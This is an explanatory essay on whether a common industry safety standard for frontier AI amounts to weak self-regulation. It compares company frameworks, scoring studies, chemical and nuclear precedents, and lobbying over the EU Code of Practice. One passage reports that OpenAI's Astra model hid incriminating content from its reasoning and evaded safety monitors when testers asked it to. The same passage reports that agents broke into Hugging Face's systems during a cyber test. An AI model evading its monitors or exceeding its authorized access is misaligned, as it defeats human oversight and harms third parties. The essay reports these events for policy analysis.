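# Critics who see a common industry safety standard for frontier AI as weak self-regulation

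## What would be harmonized, and who objects

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, publish documents called frontier safety frameworks. In its framework, a company commits to testing its models for specific severe risks and states what it will do when a test shows danger. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had each written their own. Some of these companies and a number of researchers now want to harmonize the frameworks, which means bringing them into line with one shared standard. Critics of the idea expect weak self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to itself, with no public authority able to compel compliance.

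The frameworks cover a narrow class of harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a technical report from an industry body that then had six members, lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework. The model adds danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines allow, the damage would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible way it could come about, and it could happen too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems that act against human intentions fit this description. Discrimination and surveillance, which some critics think are the harms that matter, mostly do not.

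### From risk to safeguard

OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model in the summer of 2026 is a worked example. The company tracks three risks (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself) and sets capability thresholds for them. These are levels of dangerous ability that trigger the safeguards named in a framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

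According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as Critical for cyberattacks if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

In OpenAI's tests for this, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model must turn known flaws into attacks. Because those tasks might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On these, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical,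 the first of its models to reach that level.

The safeguards had to stop criminals from using the model to cause harm and stop the model from acting without permission. To prevent criminal use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably and at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In a set of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. To prevent unauthorized action, OpenAI added monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop suspicious activity. It had also paused some training for two weeks after agents running another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test.

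OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to try. OpenAI weighed these findings and released the model on 3 September, the day it disclosed them. Its framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient, on the advice of a group of its own leaders. The company can also change that requirement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework.

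### How far the frameworks agree

METR, a research organization that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the December edition, all twelve frameworks include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven include measures to secure model weights, the numbers a thief could copy to run the model. All but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The least common element, found in seven, is an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a test can understate the danger.

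Agreement among the frameworks grew a little over 2025. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had found conditions for halting development in seven frameworks and accountability measures in ten. But these totals show only whether a framework includes an element, so a vague promise to halt counts the same as a precise one.

The difference that matters most for a common standard is the baseline against which a company measures added risk. A company using a fixed baseline compares its model with what people could do at a set date, while one using a marginal baseline compares it with whatever is available now, including rivals' models. Under a marginal baseline, a model as dangerous as one already on the market counts as adding little risk and may need fewer safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this hazard and calls it "risk creep", in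 which many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold, but the additions compound. One irresponsible release can also shift the baseline for everyone else.

In mid-2025 the Forum's members judged models against different baselines. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, while Meta asked only whether a model made "net new" outcomes possible. Three members also said their safeguards could depend on what rivals did. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if another company released a comparable system without comparable protections, provided it confirmed that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, publicly acknowledged the change, and stayed more protective than the competitor. Anthropic had a similar clause, with a promise to press for regulation. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across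 the field adopt similar protocols."

Some of the frameworks depended on each other before anyone harmonized them. This can support either side of the debate, because a shared standard might remove the excuse that a rival is doing less, or it might make the rival's lower level of safety the rule for everyone.

### The push for a common standard

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on safety together. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The Forum published a series of technical reports in 2025. In its June report on thresholds, the Forum described the baseline question as open, said the question would benefit from harmonized practices across industry, and invited outsiders to help.

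The fullest scholarly argument came from Oxford in October 2025. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of five companies with international standards for managing risk, such as ISO 31000 and the standard for medical devices. They found that the frameworks have useful features the older standards lack, including capability thresholds and testing by outsiders. They also found that the companies often don't explain what they mean by risk, why a threshold sits where it does, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, whereas an AI company's threshold is usually a description in words. They recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the approaches of the company frameworks and the older standards.

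OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Six days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered a starting point for shared safety standards.

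### The case for harmonizing

Nobody can compare the companies' frameworks as they stand, and the simplest argument for common tests is that they would partly fix this. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic has used those available in 2023. Amazon has one threshold for each risk, and OpenAI has two. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the levels within a single framework correspond to equal amounts of risk, let alone the levels in different frameworks. An outsider who knows that two models passed their makers' tests therefore learns little about which is safer.

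Companies could also share what they know. A small developer cannot easily work out alone how a terrorist might use a model to make a pathogen, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's. The Forum wants shared testing tools for this reason, and OpenAI was working with other firms on a common scale for rating such tricks while it prepared to release Astra.

A common standard could also ease competitive pressure, since a company that holds a model back is at a disadvantage to rivals that do not. The Frontier Model Forum warned that a developer might be unable to keep to a fixed standard for long unless the rest of the industry also kept to one or an international agreement set one. If every company faced the same requirement, caution would put each at less of a disadvantage. This is probably the strongest reason to harmonize, but it holds only if the standard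 binds the companies most tempted to skip it, and a voluntary standard lets them stay out.

Finally, a common standard gives lawmakers something to adopt, which has already happened in part. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to describe in it the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, asks signatories for measurable risk levels. The California law's passage on thresholds, though, adopted the form of the voluntary frameworks and let the developer choose the level of danger. A common standard, whether strict or lax, could supply the missing level.

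### Self-regulation, co-regulation and law

The critics' charges depend on who can enforce a standard, but people use "self-regulation" loosely for arrangements that differ in who can enforce them. In co-regulation, industry helps write the rules and a public authority approves or enforces them. Under full legal regulation, a legislature sets the duty and a company cannot opt out, as with the California bill.

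Two newer arrangements are mostly voluntary. One is the Accord, a set of safety commitments that six US companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that it requires internal controls and an independent outside auditor, and that President Trump called it "morally binding." *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) took the Accord to mean that the US would stick to self-regulation. The other is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

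| Arrangement | Who sets the terms | Who can compel compliance | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Member companies | No public authority | Self-regulation |
| The Code (2025) | Independent experts, with companies and others consulted | The European Commission, through the AI Act; signing is voluntary | Co-regulation |
| The Accord (2026) | The White House and six companies | No public authority, unless a later law adopts it | Self-regulation with government backing |
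| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | No public authority; its own powers are still unsettled | Self-regulation |

### The critics and their targets

Critics almost always object to a particular body, code or pledge rather than to "harmonization" by name, and an objection to one does not necessarily apply to another.

Emily Bender, a linguist and AI ethics scholar at the University of Washington, responded to the Forum's launch in 2023 by telling the Financial Times that the companies were trying to avoid regulation by asserting that they could regulate themselves. She also said that talk of machines taking over distracted from data theft, surveillance and insecure work. Her complaint is partly about scope, so a stricter threshold for biological weapons would not address it.

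Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks business influence on the EU and campaigns against corporate lobbying, criticized the access that large AI companies had to the drafting of the Code.

The journalist Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, called the Forum "mostly symbolic" because no government could impose fines or prosecute anyone under its rules. Harrison Dupré also noted that Meta and xAI were missing and that the members all had a financial incentive to ship products, but welcomed the Forum as a start. Meta has since joined, but the point about enforcement stands. The technology commentator Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, was harsher about OpenAI's November proposal, which would require proof of sufficient safeguards at each new threshold. Downes called it a fancy way of saying that there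 are no limits, but gave no argument for this. OpenAI did, however, leave open where the first threshold would lie, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, observed. Bill Gates objected more generally in September 2026, saying that self-regulation is not enough for AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

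Two other groups sometimes sound like these critics but want different things. Safety researchers such as Ziosi and colleagues find gaps in today's frameworks, but they see harmonization as the way to get a more rigorous common standard. Opponents of regulation worry that common rules would be too restrictive. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules, and a White House plan for a joint public-private regulator stalled. Both men later signed the voluntary Accord. The same account mentions a fear within the industry that SAFA would shut out developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

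Apart from these two groups, critics make three charges. The first is that the standard will be weak, because if every company has to agree, it can be no stricter than what the least willing company accepts. This assumes that the least willing company has something close to a veto, and that the others will drop to the agreed level instead of treating it as a minimum they may exceed.

The second charge is that the wrong people write the standard. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests against the public's. Companies know the most about their models, so the objection has to be that their interests make the standard worse and that outsiders have too little power to correct them.

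The third objection is that the standard displaces better regulation. Critics call it safety-washing when a company uses safety language or pledges to appear safer than its conduct warrants. Legislators who are misled may then drop a stricter law, a form of crowding out. This is a loss only if the stricter law had some chance of passing. One objection can also apply to a standard when another doesn't. Companies might write a strict standard, for example, and a weak one might not displace any law that would have passed.

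## Does agreement pull standards down?

Critics who expect a common standard to be weak rarely spell out why. The reasoning behind the phrase "lowest common denominator" has four premises:

1. A shared standard needs the consent of every company that is to follow it.
2. Companies differ in how strict a standard they will accept.
3. The least willing company therefore sets the level, since it can refuse anything stricter.
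4. Stricter companies then relax to that level, because meeting the standard earns them as much public credit as exceeding it.

Without the last step, the argument shows only that the common standard would be low. If no company relaxes its own precautions to match it, a low standard is useless, but every company remains as careful as it was before.

### An invented example

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, have frameworks that score 35, 25 and 10 on a 100-point scale of strictness. The table shows what these made-up scores would become under several kinds of agreement.

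| Case | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common standard | 35 | 25 | 10 | 23.3 |
| All settle at C's level | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C's level is a floor and nobody relaxes | 35 | 25 | 10 | 23.3 |
| An outside body imposes a floor of 25 | 35 | 25 | 25 | 28.3 |
| The same floor, but A relaxes to it | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The critics fear the outcome in the second row, where the average falls by more than half. If C's level is only a floor that any company may exceed, nothing changes unless A and B choose to lower their standards. If an outside body can overrule C, the result is better than where the companies started, even if A then does only what is required. The outcome depends on who sets the level and whether the stricter companies relax their standards.

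If one badly protected model is enough to cause a catastrophe, the lowest score matters more than the average. C was already at 10, so an agreement at 10 leaves the weakest company where it was and brings two others down to its level. The imposed floor of 25 looks better on this view because all of the improvement comes from the most dangerous company.

### How far apart the companies are

The real companies differ about as much as the invented ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings of equal weight: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary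 commitment, with a firm promise scoring higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Even the top scores were low, partly because the benchmark describes what older industries took decades to develop. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms an outsider could check.

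The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. A company can also earn points for capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model. And the researchers' organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Still, the fourfold gap between first and last is too large for scoring judgments alone to explain.

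Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. By the same method, a text made of the weakest existing provision on each criterion could score no more than Cohere's 8%, since Cohere does at least as well as the weakest provision on every criterion. A common standard built entirely from what companies have already written could therefore score anywhere from 8% or less to 54%.

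The room for improvement is greatest in governance, where the best existing practices together score 75% and the median company scores 20%. OpenAI has a standing group that advises its leaders on safety, G42 has a management committee for AI risk, and Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy. Few companies have copied any of these, though doing so would require no scientific advance. In risk analysis, by contrast, the best existing practices together score only 39%, possibly because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

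The companies might still not agree to the 54% version. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that then led in model capabilities. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

### Who has a veto

The least willing company can keep a standard weak only if the others need its signature. Each company that promised a framework at the Seoul summit could choose its own threshold for unacceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues found that six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework, and that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. The most reluctant companies did not need to veto anything, because they could sign and do nothing or decline to sign.

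The Seoul text is the closest thing to a test of the critics' argument in frontier AI, and the result was mixed. Agreement did produce a weak text, because it left each signatory to decide the hard question of what level to set. But the spread from 8% to 34% shows that the signatories did not all choose the lowest level. The test is limited because the text set no common level for the stricter companies to fall to.

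A smaller group can agree on a stricter standard. The three companies behind the planned SAFA scored 34%, 33% and 20%, so even the least willing of them would be much stricter than Cohere. But companies outside the group would carry on as before. It is hard to see how a voluntary standard could be both strict and widely adopted while reluctant companies are free to leave.

Formal standards bodies can reduce the risk that agreement pulls standards down. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, wants bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to draw up a common list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. ISO works by consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition from any important group. This doesn't require unanimity, so one company acting alone has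 no formal veto.

Pistillo also suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could first find preliminary agreement among developers. That would be quicker, but outsiders would join after the companies had settled on a draft, so the least willing member could regain much of the influence that the formal process takes away.

### Do stricter companies relax?

Several companies have weakened their frameworks even though there was no common standard to fall back to. In the best-known case, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it may relax its safeguards if a rival is less careful. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The same update removed persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people's beliefs, from the framework and left it to OpenAI's other policies.

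The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival offers limited protection. In the invented example, it would stop A from matching C's 10 but would let A fall from 35 to 11. The condition that OpenAI must not meaningfully raise the overall risk is stronger, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both companies' scores fell. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had been AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to double the 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers only to "historical rates." It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers fuller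 versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can simplify a public document without changing what it does, but neither company published a clear justification that would let outsiders tell whether its practices had changed.

Anthropic, the highest scorer, did explain why it changed its policy. Until February 2026, the policy implied that the company would stop developing or releasing a model if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped this and separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that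 unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead."

Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest security measures alone.

Commentators disagree about how much the policy weakened. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read it as "basically giving up on hard commitments." Williams and Freund were more favorable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, noting that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and that its old clause about competitors had already made its promises conditional. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it might lower, but it now starts from a lower level that it will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead. For instance, protection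 against model theft by state-backed hackers became a recommendation for the industry.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Many had modeled those frameworks on Anthropic's, so a retreat by the strictest company could spread without any agreement.

These revisions support the critics' claim that strict companies relax, but not their explanation, which is that a common standard earns the same credit as a stricter one. Anthropic's explanation and OpenAI's clause both concern rivals that might do less. Doing less also saves money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which a rival avoids if it skips such monitoring.

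If competition is the cause, a common standard might slow the decline. Anthropic promises in its policy to match or exceed its leading competitors' protections, and to delay its own models until it does, if it has strong evidence that all of those competitors can make a strong case that their most capable models are safe. A strict standard that they demonstrably met could therefore lead Anthropic to strengthen its own protections.

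This also means that critics should compare a common standard with what would happen without one. If competition would have lowered A from 35 to 25 anyway, the average without an agreement would be 20. A common standard that prevented A's fall would then be worth having even if C never improved, but a standard at C's level would still be worse than no agreement.

There is some evidence that strict companies do not always relax their standards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that the company was holding back its newest model while researchers developed new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic announced the delay nine months after dropping its implied promise to pause, though it had clarified in April, in an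 update on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), that it remained free to pause. The delay is good evidence that a company may exceed its written policy, but weaker evidence that it will keep doing so, because Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes.

On paper, OpenAI treats the law as a minimum. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations in California and the EU, while the older Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

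A company is rewarded for exceeding a standard only if outsiders can see the difference. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed grading frameworks from A to F so that companies wanting to look responsible would compete for better grades. Something like this happened early on, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one in 2023. A simple pass mark could weaken the incentive to compete, while a published score would preserve it. But graders disagree, so a company can't count on getting credit for being stricter. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it looked at more than the frameworks.

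Anthropic comes close to agreeing with the critics about who should decide the level. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

Two older industries have had common standards long enough to show results. The US chemical industry's program, Responsible Care, is the critics' strongest example. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and turned the public against chemical companies. The main US trade association launched Responsible Care a few years later and required its members to adopt codes of good practice on issues like pollution and accident prevention. For its first decade or so, the program had no outside inspectors and no real penalties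 for members that ignored the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which US plants must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry, and then compared members with non-members. Members improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and do little.

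Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways unrelated to the program. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the program. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that companies make less effort once they can claim membership, although neither study could observe managers' reasons.

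The comparison applies fairly well to AI standards that have no inspectors or penalties. The problem may even be worse in AI, because researchers used a compulsory public register of emissions to catch the chemical companies, and AI has no equivalent measure of risk. But the chemical association had well over a hundred members, many of them unknown to the public. A dozen AI companies under constant scrutiny would find it harder to avoid notice within a group.

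Defenders of self-regulation usually cite nuclear power instead. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company running a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant. It grades the plants and shares the grades with the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, so that the head of a badly run plant faces the disapproval of peers. The industry's insurer has also used the grades in setting premiums. INPO aims for excellence, well above the legal minimum, and plants became much more reliable in the years that followed. Government rules tightened over the same period, so not all of the improvement can be credited to INPO.

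The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power everywhere, which gave every company a reason to care about how the worst company performed. Rees also found that INPO depended on the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for change, and the company's top executives left.

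INPO resembles the case in the fourth row of the invented example, in which an outside body sets a floor and some companies stay above it. AI companies may share nuclear operators' sense of being hostages to one another, since a catastrophe caused by one would probably bring harsh rules on all. But INPO also benefited from limited competition. Most nuclear operators were regional monopolies at the time, so they could share methods and admit failures without losing customers, whereas AI companies compete directly for the same customers.

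The other missing condition is a regulator able to shut a plant. No US agency licenses frontier models. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, but the developer can weaken its promises before it breaks them. The fine may encourage vaguer promises. Without a stronger authority behind it, an AI version of INPO would be in the position INPO was in at Peach Bottom before 1987, when it could see the problem but could not make the company fix it.

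## Who writes the common rules: the dispute over the EU Code

The Code is a form of co-regulation backed by a regulator that can fine companies, so its critics have focused on who wrote it. They say the largest US companies had too much influence over the text, which would make it a case of regulatory capture.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss reserve the term "regulatory capture" for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. That is harder to prove than everyday use of the term suggests. Critics of the Code often treat three claims as one: that companies had more access to the drafters than anyone else, that the text became weaker, and that the access caused the weakening. The first two can be true without the third, because companies can attend every meeting and still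 fail to persuade the drafters, who can weaken a text because governments or lawyers object to it.

### The drafting and the text

The AI Act only outlines the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, so legislators called for a code to fill in the detail. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that in September 2024 the European Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft it, and that about 1,000 participants could comment. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marta Ziosi, who later led the Oxford comparison of company frameworks with older standards.

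The drafters received 427 submissions before they began writing and 354 on their first draft, as they reported in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A third draft followed in March 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, they said they had expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies.

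Under this chapter, a company writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. For each model, it identifies the risks, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It may go ahead only if they are. It must also explain its decision in a report for the AI Office.

Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it sets measurable tiers of model capability, similar to capability thresholds, including at least one that the model has not reached.

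The company still decides where to set the tiers. In the second draft, the experts wanted tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, but the final rules on tiers don't require this. Like the California law, the Code therefore harmonizes the procedure more than the level of safety. But a company that chooses a lax level has to justify it to a regulator, which is more than most of the voluntary arrangements require.

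### Who had access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that also tracks lobbying, investigated the process before the final text came out. They interviewed participants and analyzed lobby papers, some of them confidential, for Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025.

The investigators found that companies developing models had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. The reported invitation list included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organizations had no access to these workshops and, sources told the investigators, never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them.

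In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the top ten, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meeting, so they reacted with emojis. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said organizers were by then telling them that only minor changes were possible.

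Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but their workshops with the drafters gave them more influence than others got from a place in an online queue.

A Commission spokesperson told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's announcement *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, which offered dedicated workshops to model developers and representatives of national governments. Additional workshops for civil society were still only planned.

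A better defense is that legislators had chosen to treat the groups differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act gives model developers the leading role in drafting and other groups a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the process could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. The drafters also needed to know whether companies could comply with the Code. None of this explains why the companies had to meet the drafters in private, or why others could not see the minutes.

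The gap seems to have widened toward the end. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a few leading US companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission.

The two campaign groups also objected to the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that in mid-2025 they prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. One of the firms, Wavestone, had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services.

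According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarized written comments, so they could have affected which objections reached the drafters. The groups showed a possible motive but gave no example of a consultant distorting a comment. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

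### The view from a standards committee

Companies are also prominent in formal standards bodies, the obvious alternative to a specially drafted code. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* examined JTC21, the committee writing European standards under the AI Act. The committee's standards mostly concern "high-risk" uses of AI, in areas like education and the workplace, rather than frontier models.

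The committee publishes no membership list, so the group relied mainly on LinkedIn profiles and identified 143 members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The Commission put the real membership at more than 200. If none of the unidentified members worked for companies or consultancies, the 78 who did would make up less than 40%. But the Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards.

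A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. A single company may therefore be able to make its view look like the view of several countries, which is a problem for proposals, like Pistillo's, to develop frontier standards through consensus at ISO.

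The side with more members did not always prevail. According to an expert on the committee, large US companies pushed it to adopt an existing ISO standard for managing AI. Other members objected that the standard dealt with an organization's processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The Commission also found that the standard addressed risks to the organization rather than to people's health, safety and rights. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

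### What changed between drafts

In a confidential paper on the second draft of the Code, Meta called it "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation. Its top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google and Microsoft told EU governments that the draft went beyond the AI Act. They also asked, in identical wording, for the assessment of large-scale illegal discrimination to become optional, and the third draft made that change.

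Corporate Europe Observatory also found weaker copyright rules in the third draft. For example, a duty to carry out copyright checks on third-party datasets became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information." The final text reversed only some of the changes.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Must assess | Optional | Must consider, then decide whether it qualifies as a systemic risk |
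| Privacy and other fundamental rights | Must consider | Optional | Must consider, then decide whether they qualify |
| Testing by outsiders | Required | Requirement strengthened | Required, with exceptions |
| Publishing safety documents | Encouraged, with redactions | Only where necessary | Summaries, only where necessary |
| Performance indicators | Provisional examples | None | None |

Losing the performance indicators probably mattered least. One would have measured the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. A company could have met that target even if it set those levels far too high. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

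According to *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, firmer commitments replaced the "best efforts" wording throughout the copyright chapter.

### Fundamental rights

The change in scope drew the most protest. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission. They complained that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary," according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). They said legislators had never intended this.

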